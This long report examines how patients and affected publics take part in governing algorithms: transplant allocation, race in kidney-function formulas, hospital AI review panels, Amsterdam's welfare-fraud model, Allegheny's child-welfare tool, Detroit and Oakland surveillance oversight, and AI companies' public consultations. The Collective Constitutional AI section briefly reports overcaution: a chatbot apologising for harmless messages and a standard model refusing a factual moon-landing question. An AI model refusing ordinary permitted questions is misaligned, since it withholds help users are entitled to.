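Before the new rules, patients who were incompatible with at least 99 percent of donors got 2.4 percent of the transplants. Soon after the change they got 13.4 percent, and the figure then fell as the backlog cleared. Hendrix reports that Robinson described a chart on which the transplant rates of different racial groups drew closer together after 2014. One drawback was that more recipients needed dialysis for a while after the operation, probably because many had already spent years on it. These figures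 compare the periods before and after the change, so other developments may explain part of the difference, but the timing fits the new rules well.

Patients had no veto over any of this. Federal rules reserve at least a quarter of the seats on the transplant network's board for candidates, recipients, donors and their families, but the other members can outvote them. Patients had influence because the registry showed everyone how a proposal would affect people of each age before it took effect. Robinson once believed that publishing the data would be enough, but he came to think that people also needed the charts, plain-language summaries and yearly audits, all of which cost money. He also found that participants changed each other's minds about what was fair, whereas he had expected officials to be able to dig up public opinion "the way you might mine coal".

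Geography was another large source of unfairness. Officials had acknowledged geographical disparities by 2005, according to Robeznieks, yet Robinson found that the debates about the formula scarcely mentioned them. The country was divided into zones with arbitrary borders, and a patient in one zone could have several times the chance of a similar patient in another. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because the rules would have offered a lung from just across the New Jersey border to a less sick person there first. The network changed the lung rules within days, and later replaced the kidney zones with circles around the donor's hospital. Ten years of meetings had not produced these changes. The debate about the formula had also left out the patients whom doctors never put on the list.

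Britain's system for matching donated livers to patients shows what can happen when officials do not act on patients' warnings. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* reports that patient groups had warned of a bias against the young, which researchers confirmed in 2024. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The British formula, like the one rejected in Dallas, aims to extend life, but it counts only five years of benefit, so a 30-year-old who might gain 40 years from a transplant gets credit for at most five. Because a formula meant to save years of life can disadvantage old people in one version and young people in another, somebody has to simulate each version's results by age.

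### Removing race from the kidney-function formula

Patients can join the American kidney transplant waiting list before they need dialysis if a blood test shows their kidney function has fallen to 20 or below, on a scale where healthy young adults score about 100. Laboratories calculate the score from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For many years they also used race, and a widely used formula from 2009 raised the score by 16 percent if the patient was Black.

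A white woman with a score of 19 could join the transplant list and begin to build up waiting time. A Black woman of the same age with the same creatinine level would score 22 and have to wait until her kidneys got worse. Researchers had added the race adjustment because Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. They often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but that explanation was never well established, and race is a poor guide to an individual's muscle mass.

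Medical students and doctors campaigned against the adjustment, and several hospitals dropped it. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, a patient charity, and the American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, formed a task force to find a replacement. Two of its members, Glenda Roberts and Curtis Warfield, were kidney patients. In September 2021 the task force recommended a new formula that did not include race.

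The recommendation was not binding on hospitals, but the transplant network could set rules that were. From July 2022, it prohibited race-based formulas in calculating waiting time. In January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-free formula and apply to correct their waiting times. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 people had received additional waiting-time credit, averaging two years. The corrections did not increase the supply of kidneys, so other candidates moved down the list, though they had been ahead partly because of a flaw in the formula.

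The new formula is not more accurate for everyone. In the study that introduced it, the formula underestimated Black participants' kidney function by 3.6 points on average and overestimated other people's by 3.9. An underestimate can lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or turn away a healthy would-be kidney donor. The task force therefore also urged wider use of a second blood test, cystatin C, which makes the estimate more accurate when combined with creatinine.

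Patients had a larger part in this decision than in most, though students and doctors began the campaign, and no one can say what would have happened without the two patient members. The remedy is more unusual than the patient seats, because the network corrected the formula for future patients and also made hospitals find the people whom the old one had delayed, including those who never knew that race was part of the calculation.

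### Patient members in standards for medical AI

Developers of newer medical AI systems also involve patients, usually before anyone has measured the system's effects. STANDING Together is an international project that sets standards on bias in health data. Its final recommendations, published in December 2024, have 29 points, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them. Under these, developers should, for example, state which groups are missing from the data and check whether a tool works less well for some patients than for others. The FDA's patient committee had discussed similar ideas in 2020.

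Members of the public helped to develop the standards, and some of them reflected on the experience in *Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024). The lead author, Jacqui Gath, belongs to Independent Cancer Patients' Voice, a British group. These members had a real part in the work, but more than 350 people contributed to the recommendations, so it is hard to trace any particular requirement to the patients. They also had no power to stop a tool. The standards are voluntary, and a developer who ignores them faces no penalty unless a regulator, hospital or journal requires them.

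### The patient panel at Stanford

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, asks patients about individual AI tools. It requires a formal review of each proposed use, and an ethics team called HEAL-AI does part of it. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the team interviews eight to ten people about a tool, including its developers, the staff who would use it and patients, and aims to finish within 30 days.

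The team's Patient Partner Panel started with ten patients in autumn 2024, and the team had recruited 14 in all by April 2026. According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, the members come from the hospital's existing programme for patient volunteers. Some had long careers in computer science, while others are new to AI. The team trains them and pays them for their time. Before each discussion, four members receive a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff. They then discuss its problems on a video call. The whole panel can suggest changes to the draft report.

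One question for the panel is how to balance a tool's false alarms against its missed cases. Suppose software predicts which patients will suddenly get worse. If the threshold for an alert is low, nurses will waste time on false alarms and may begin to ignore them. With a higher threshold, the software will miss some patients who need help. Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but someone still has to choose the balance between them, and that choice affects patients.

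*Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a year the patients were giving useful advice without slowing the reviews. People who had spent a lot of time in the hospital could point out problems in the routines where a tool would be used. Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* says patients have influenced decisions on subjects including overnight blood draws, missed diagnoses and excessive alerts. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from two of the panel's members and the people who run it. A stronger test would compare the hospital's decisions on similar tools with and without the patients' advice.

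The panel cannot block a tool. An executive committee receives the ethics report and decides. HEAL-AI reports that its assessments sometimes help the hospital reject a tool, so the patients may have contributed to a rejection. On the scale from a notice in the waiting room to a veto, the panel is near the fourth step, a compulsory review. But the review is required only by the hospital's own policy, which future management could drop without breaking any law.

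Even this arrangement is stronger than many. At the Mayo Clinic, another large American hospital system, researchers and managers can bring AI projects to an advisory board of patients and community members, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. If a board sees only the projects that others choose to bring, it may miss the ones that would worry it most.

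### Lay members of UK data access committees

In Britain, some patients have a say before a tool exists, through the data access committees that decide who may use a collection of medical records or scans. Developers often need such data to train their systems. *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compares these committees with citizens' juries and patient advisory groups. Citizens' juries represent the population best, because organisers choose a cross-section of it, but they usually meet once, publish a report and disband. Patient advisory groups last longer and learn more, though their members are disproportionately white, older, middle-class and well educated. Data access committees represent the public least well, as most have only one or two lay members, but those members take part in the decision itself.

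That makes theirs the most powerful of the three seats, since the committee can deny a research project access to the data. The lay members cannot do this alone, because they are usually a small minority. Some committees have no lay members and rely on data protection specialists to speak for the public, which is proxy participation. McKay and colleagues also note that little is known about how these committees choose their members.

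Refusing to share data may not stop a tool from being built, because the developer may get similar scans from another hospital or country. A committee that approves the data also has no say over how a hospital later uses the finished product. For example, a patient on the committee might accept research on predicting missed appointments and then find that a clinic uses the tool to give double-booked slots to the patients it expects to be absent. To prevent that, the committee would need to put conditions on the product's use into the data contract, and somebody would have to enforce them.

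In an account for Understanding Patient Data, a British group that works on the use of health records, two NHS patients and an ethics specialist described their four years on such a committee. The committee serves the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a partnership that develops and deploys AI. They have examined contracts and infrastructure plans, written guidance for developers, and reviewed many projects. They also hold private meetings where patients can go over anything unclear, and the ethics specialist can then raise the patients' points with the executives without naming them.

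Stephen, one of the patients, judges the public involvement that developers claim in their proposals by looking for something that changed after they talked to patients. To find out who has power, the three recommend asking who makes the final decision and checking whether that matches what the project told its patients. Their article gives no example of a project that the committee refused. A good committee may rarely need to refuse a project if developers improve their plans beforehand, but an outsider cannot tell such a committee from one that approves everything.

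### Which patients get a seat

When a committee has one or two seats for patients, a great deal depends on who fills them. Nicholas and del Castillo, in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare from a Patient's Perspective*, consulted 18 people for the European Patients' Forum, including patients, their representatives and technologists. Representatives of people with deadly rare diseases mostly wanted AI to advance faster. One of them could not see how it would do harm, but said, "Harms from not using AI; yes, I can describe those." Representatives of patients with mental illness were more afraid of it. They knew of cases such as the British government's use of an algorithm to look for benefit fraud, which campaigners said targeted disabled people.

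Eighteen people are too few to show how common either view is, but the same disagreement divided the AIDS activists over saquinavir. A hospital with a single patient seat could get opposite advice on the same tool depending on whom it appointed. Paying for travel and childcare would widen the choice, but it would not help everyone. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* points out that even invited patients often lack the resources to take part fully. Many people on the kidney list were too ill to travel to Dallas and address a room full of surgeons, as Clive Grawe did.

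## People subject to public agencies' algorithms

A kidney patient who dislikes the allocation rules still wants a kidney, but a parent reported for neglect by a neighbour does not want anything from the county's risk score, nor does a resident whose face a police camera has recorded want anything from that system. They can suggest improvements, but many would rather the agency did not use the system at all. The table compares how officials had to respond to such objections in one Dutch city and three American places.

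| System | Who could object | What officials had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check, which flagged welfare applications for investigation | An official council of benefit recipients and their advocates | Weigh its advice |
| Allegheny County's screening tool, which scores families reported for neglect | Organisations invited to meetings | Nothing |
| Detroit's police facial recognition | Residents, at public hearings | Listen and, since 2021, hold a vote before the police use new technology, except in emergencies |
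| Oakland's surveillance technology | A commission of nine volunteers | Consider its recommendation before approving anything |

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2021 the Dutch government resigned because officials using an algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. Amsterdam had begun designing Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications, in 2019, and its welfare staff hoped to show that a city could use such a tool fairly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the process they wanted to improve. A caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or turn up at the applicant's home. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

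Smart Check was to replace the caseworker's initial review of applications. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were likely to contain serious errors. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 was flagged for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

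City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. The council had up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for benefit recipients, and the rest went to organisations representing them, including unions. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that created the council, required the city's executive to weigh the council's advice expressly but allowed the executive to reject it.

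In March 2022, after three meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It said only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. It also said that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s.

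The city acted on the parts of this advice that it could build into the model. Staff removed age and other inputs that might discriminate, reduced the total number of inputs, and then continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed to Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. The elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, just before the pilot.

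### The bias tests and the pilot

In the first test, staff ran the model on recent applications and had experts check its flags, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch citizenship, 177 of them wrongly. It flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. Applicants without citizenship were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged for investigation.

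However, the same figures can make the model look biased against Dutch applicants. About 40 percent of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 percent for other applicants, so a flag was weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant. A model generally cannot equalise both measures if one group's applications need investigating more often than another's, so the city had to choose. It chose the first because it wanted every group to bear the same share of needless investigations.

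Staff ran the same test on the caseworkers and found them biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals. Few agencies test their caseworkers for bias before replacing them with software.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where someone with a non-Western nationality had made a serious error counted for less, and cases where such a person had done nothing wrong counted for more. The team did the reverse for Western nationalities. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not tested for that.

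The live pilot began in spring 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The earlier bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

The city gives a more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has stronger evidence because it obtained the model and published its figures. But privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they relied on the city to run their tests. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

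In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" an algorithm with a large bias. The Participation Council got what it had asked for, but 20 months late and after the city had spent about €500,000. Its advice may have made Groot Wassink's decision easier, but the pilot results were reason enough. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights expert advising the city, had also just recommended ending the pilot.

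The city can argue that without this project nobody would have measured the bias of the caseworkers, who still handle applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, complained that ending it was simply "a decision to go back to the analog process". Van der Vliet replied that the council had always said the old process discriminated. But the tests on recent applications had already exposed the caseworkers' bias, so the city did not need a live pilot to learn about it. A council with a veto could have allowed those tests and refused the pilot.

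The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the council was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check. A new advisory council followed a year later under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city executive picked its first members, whereas the old council had nominated its own. Former members of the old council may not join, officially to give other people a turn.

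### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Benefit recipients in Amsterdam at least had someone to object on their behalf, whereas official documents about a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, do not show that anyone consulted the affected families.

When someone reports a child as neglected, a call screener must run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before deciding whether the county should investigate. The tool, in use since August 2016, draws on records from 21 sources, including child protection, jail bookings, and publicly funded mental health and addiction services. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. If a family has several children, the screener sees only the highest score. For scores at the top of the scale, the tool recommends an investigation by default, though a supervisor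 can override it. State law requires the county to investigate all reports of abuse, whatever the score.

These records contain less about a family that pays for private therapy than about one that relies on public clinics, so critics say the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) calls community engagement "a priority" and lists six meetings about the project. At three of them, the department gathered early feedback from outside organisations and funders. The other three were open meetings, to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department says the feedback influenced the tool, but the document gives no example of a change.

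In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) searched the county's documents for signs that the families themselves had taken part. They found agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but no parent or child whom the tool might score, so the families participated only by proxy. Advocacy groups may have put the parents' case well, but a service provider that works with the county has other interests to protect. The discussion at the meetings also seems to have been narrow. When asked whether the tool would collect new data on families, presenters answered that it used only data the county already owned. That would not satisfy a parent who objected to what the county was doing with the data.

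Both the county and researchers found families to consult. Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) lists feedback sessions with families, and fathers in particular, for Hello Baby, a later programme for parents of newborns. In 2019, when the screening tool had been running for almost three years, Anna Brown and colleagues, including two of the tool's designers, published a study based on workshops with families in the child welfare system. Many of the families already distrusted the system, which made them uneasy about its use of algorithms.

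### What the evaluations of the Allegheny tool found

To its credit, the county was unusually open. It published the tool's methods and commissioned an ethical review and two outside evaluations before most agencies had considered doing so. The ethical reviewers argued that ignoring the most accurate predictor available would be hard to justify.

The early results were mixed. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found that the tool may have slightly reduced the accuracy of decisions not to investigate and that it halted a downward trend in the rate of investigations.

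Later studies are more favourable, especially on race. In the county, 13.5 percent of residents are Black, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Beforehand, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the racial gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or about half. Wrong decisions of both kinds became less common for Black and white children. To check the result for removals, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the tool plays no part in deciding whether to investigate them.

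Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so their findings need some independent support. *Better Together* (2025) provides a little, from an experiment with a similar tool in which access to the scores reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children, though the estimates are imprecise.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, confirmed their earlier finding that the Allegheny tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did. In the original analysis, the score alone produced a 20 percent gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9 percent. This is compatible with the findings of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared workers with and without the tool, whereas Stapleton and colleagues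 compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone. The tool could produce more unequal decisions than people when it works alone and still help them decide more evenly. The workers also seem to use their own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a period when a fault produced incorrect scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the incorrect ones.

These studies make a reasonable case for the tool, but they do not answer the complaint about poverty. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that poverty does increase the risk of maltreatment. If so, signs of poverty would make the score more accurate. A parent could accept that and still say that a family short of money needs help with the rent rather than an investigation. The county says its staff can use the score to offer services instead. Accuracy tests cannot settle how often staff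 should do this or whether the county should score families at all. Parents needed a chance to argue about these questions in 2014, when the county was choosing a supplier.

### Detroit's police facial recognition

Detroit residents got a public hearing on police facial recognition and took part in it. In 2017, the police began adding the technology to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Pandey and Saxena write that the department signed its contract with the supplier, DataWorks Plus, without asking the public. Protests followed, and in 2019 the city's civilian police board limited the technology to still images in investigations of serious crimes.

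By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing the contract at successive hearings. On 29 September the organiser Tawana Petty told the city council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities banned it. The council voted six to three to extend the contract. Councilmember James Tate explained that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice.

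Victims are affected people too, and Tate was entitled to give their wishes a lot of weight. But he had not answered Petty's objection that a mostly Black city was using technology that made more mistakes with Black faces. The procedure did not require him to, because her testimony was only consultative input.

The campaigners won a stronger rule in 2021, when the council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police use any new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", or emergencies. According to Pandey and Saxena, the ordinance lets the police define these and moves the approval into closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope", because the police could keep extending an emergency.

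Some exception is sensible, since police searching for a kidnapped child cannot wait for a hearing. But if the department that wants the technology also decides what counts as an emergency, the ordinance depends on that department's restraint.

The firmest limits came from a lawsuit. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home after the software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city settled his case and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. Williams could sue only because he had already suffered the kind of injury that Petty had asked the council to prevent.

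### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Activists in Oakland, California, organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub for camera and sensor feeds from the port and the city. They then secured a legal check before the city's next surveillance purchase. In January 2016, Oakland created the Privacy Advisory Commission, which has nine volunteer members.

The city's surveillance ordinance, passed later and amended in 2021, requires the city council to consider the commission's recommendation before it approves any surveillance technology. The council must also decide that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected. The city must then report every year on how it uses the technology. The commission cannot block a purchase, but officials must by law consult it, much like the compulsory patient panel in the earlier hospital example.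 In 2019 the council also banned city departments from using facial recognition, which Detroit's protesters had failed to achieve.

The law did not guarantee that officials would cooperate. In 2021 Secure Justice, a non-profit led by the commission's chair, sued the city, claiming that the police and the city attorney's office had not handed over documents the commission had asked for. The commissioners had no full-time staff to pursue such requests. Without documents, a reviewer has to trust the police or advise against everything. Still, Secure Justice could take the police to court for breaking a specific rule, while Petty had no such rule to rely on when the council ignored her argument.

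The commission is also not quite made up of affected people. The mayor and council members choose the commissioners, who tend to know about privacy and technology but may never have been stopped because of a licence-plate reader.

### The argument that agencies lose the demand not to deploy

Pandey and Saxena think the American cases have a common cause. An agency accounts for a consultation through its records, and it usually decides beforehand to record the number of meetings, who attended, and which topics came up. A request to remove one input from a model is easy to log and gives the staff something to do, but a demand to abandon the model has no obvious place on the form. The agency can then report, truthfully, that it consulted the community, although its records omit the most important objection. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", borrowing the idea from the political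 scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society to administer it.

They do not expect friendlier workshops or more detailed records to help, because the categories are fixed before anyone speaks. They do not blame bad faith. They add that speaking for years without an answer is itself a harm. After her long campaign in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted".

Their evidence is 22 documents, eight about Allegheny and seven about each of the other two places. These include contracts, ordinances, evaluations and reports of meetings. For each document they looked at five things:

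- whether affected people speak in it, or appear only in summaries or numbers
- the words used for what they contributed, such as "feedback" or "opposition"
- the reasons given for the decision
- where in the document the public appears
- what people said elsewhere that the document leaves out.

The Allegheny statement about six meetings has the county as its subject and gives the number of meetings, but not what anyone from the public said at them. Oakland's ordinance requires the city council to consider the commission's view before it acts.

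This method works well for studying official language, but it is a limited way to find out what happened, since a parent might have spoken at an Allegheny meeting without anyone writing it down. The two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and did not publish a measure of how often they agreed. They planned to include a community document for each place, but all eight documents on their Allegheny list are official. For the Detroit vote they used a radio station's report, which cannot show how the council's own minutes treated Petty's words. They chose the three places to illustrate different outcomes, so they cannot say how common each outcome is.

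Pandey and Saxena did not study Amsterdam, and it fits their argument only in part. Much as they would predict, city staff picked out the requests they could use. But the city's own account also records that the Participation Council wanted the project to stop, a demand officials were free to disregard. Detroit looks similar, since the councillors heard the demand and voted against it. Allegheny is the best example of an objection that never reached the record.

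Because of this difference, Pandey and Saxena's recommendation that agencies publish demands not to deploy would have helped in Allegheny but not in Amsterdam. Their other proposals, drawn from Oakland, would help in more places. They want a legal power to refuse that exists before any consultation begins, an independent review body with its own funding, a burden of proof on the agency, and a yearly review that the agency must pass to keep using the system. They say they would be refuted by a single public AI system over which a community gained real control through good design methods alone, without legal power from outside, but they found none. Even the Scandinavian projects that pioneered participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s had trade union backing, and works councils give some employees comparable legal standing today.

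### Participation in other AI projects

In 2023, Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed more than 80 papers on participatory AI. According to Pandey and Saxena's summary, most projects consulted people or used proxies for them, without giving those most at risk any power over the result. The review is now three years old and mostly covers projects that researchers had written up.

A newer collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks more encouraging. In its online atlas of 131 projects, 95 of them from an earlier review, the most common forms of participation were community-led work, joint design and roles in governance. But the atlas included only projects whose public documents showed some way for affected people, their representatives or front-line staff to influence decisions, so it cannot show how often agencies share that influence. The searches were also mainly in English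 and German, which may partly explain the concentration of projects in Europe and North America.

The atlas is more useful on timing. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in building or training the model. The best time to object to the whole idea is while the problem is being defined, because the agency has not yet spent its money. But many entries do not record when a project ended, so it is hard to tell whether an objection ever stopped one.

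A 2025 study by Mengchen Dong of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and two colleagues suggests that an agency would be misled if it saved time by polling the general public instead of asking benefit recipients. The researchers asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept AI in benefit decisions if it gave faster answers but made more mistakes. People in general tolerated a small loss of accuracy, but benefit recipients were consistently less willing to accept AI. People who did not claim benefits overestimated how willing recipients would be, even when they were paid for accurate guesses.

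The choices in the study were hypothetical, and recipients did not all agree. But recipients are a minority of the public, so an ordinary poll mostly measures the opinions of people whose rent does not depend on the decision. Officials and experts who speak for recipients may misjudge what recipients want in the same way.

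## Consultations run by AI companies

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. Amsterdam had to consult a council that included benefit recipients, but no law required the companies to consult anyone, and they mostly chose samples of the general population.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic was already training its chatbot, Claude, on a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff had compiled from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the experiment, members of the public wrote the principles instead of Anthropic's staff.

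*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's own account of the consultation, reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. People could take part only if they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In a pilot without this screening, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements.

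The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything it thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", although some participants may have cared more about that than about the chatbot's politeness.

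Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one about twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would have just missed it, with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

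*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because multiplying the groups' scores stopped the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one. But the multiplication also removed the most serious disagreements. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty first. Neither passed, so the public constitution did not settle the question. Half of all the statements scored 0.70 or more, but many were ones few people would dispute, such as "AI should be respectful".

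Staff reworded each successful statement as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a second model compared pairs of possible answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the chatbot learned to prefer such answers. In the first attempts, the chatbot responded to "hey" by apologising for its "inappropriate and harmful" earlier responses, so the team had to give harmlessness less weight.

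### The results and the 2026 constitution

The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on balanced information and the needs of people with disabilities. To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Raters preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic had reported no significant difference. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, especially disability, though the improvement was small. It was also more likely to state facts. When asked whether the moon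 landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

Nobody directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both on the same prompts, many of which may have been unrelated to the public's principles. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake.

Anthropic never released the public model, but the experiment did have a small effect on a product. In March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, its new family of models.

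In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons for Claude's values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" as its authors and thanks outside reviewers for their feedback. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) criticizes the constitution for not mentioning the 2023 experiment and for using none of the experiment's lessons. The criticism about lessons may be too strong. Anthropic says the constitution asks Claude to draw on the full range of religious, secular and political viewpoints, which is close to the balance the 2023 participants wanted. But there is no sign that Anthropic included this because of them.

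Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks in 2026 with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. A discussion of how mentors act as an external conscience led staff to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments. Claude then misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, though the company does not yet know how much of the improvement came from simply pausing to reflect. Anthropic plans to talk next to groups including lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. It may learn a lot from these groups, but it chooses which ones to consult.

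### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input. The winners came from 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). One team, led by Andrew Konya, had members of the American public develop rules for how a chatbot should handle subjects such as medical advice. Konya and colleagues reported that the process took two weeks, cost about $10,000 for more than 1,500 participants, and produced rules that at least 75 percent of people supported. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the grant projects also ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in the choice of participants, and difficulty combining views on divisive issues.

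OpenAI then set up a team to continue this work. In 2025 the team compared public opinion with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without having read the rules. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

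The people's judgments matched the language model's about 80 percent of the time. The model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules, so this agreement is weaker support for them than it sounds. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers turned these into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

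OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes three of the outcomes:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants wanted, because of the danger of mass manipulation.
- It postponed allowing erotica for adults, which a large share of participants supported, until it had better safeguards.

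OpenAI's two refusals are defensible, because a participant judging one answer has no reason to consider the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. But the change OpenAI accepted clarified an existing rule, while the two it rejected would have changed what its models were allowed to do.

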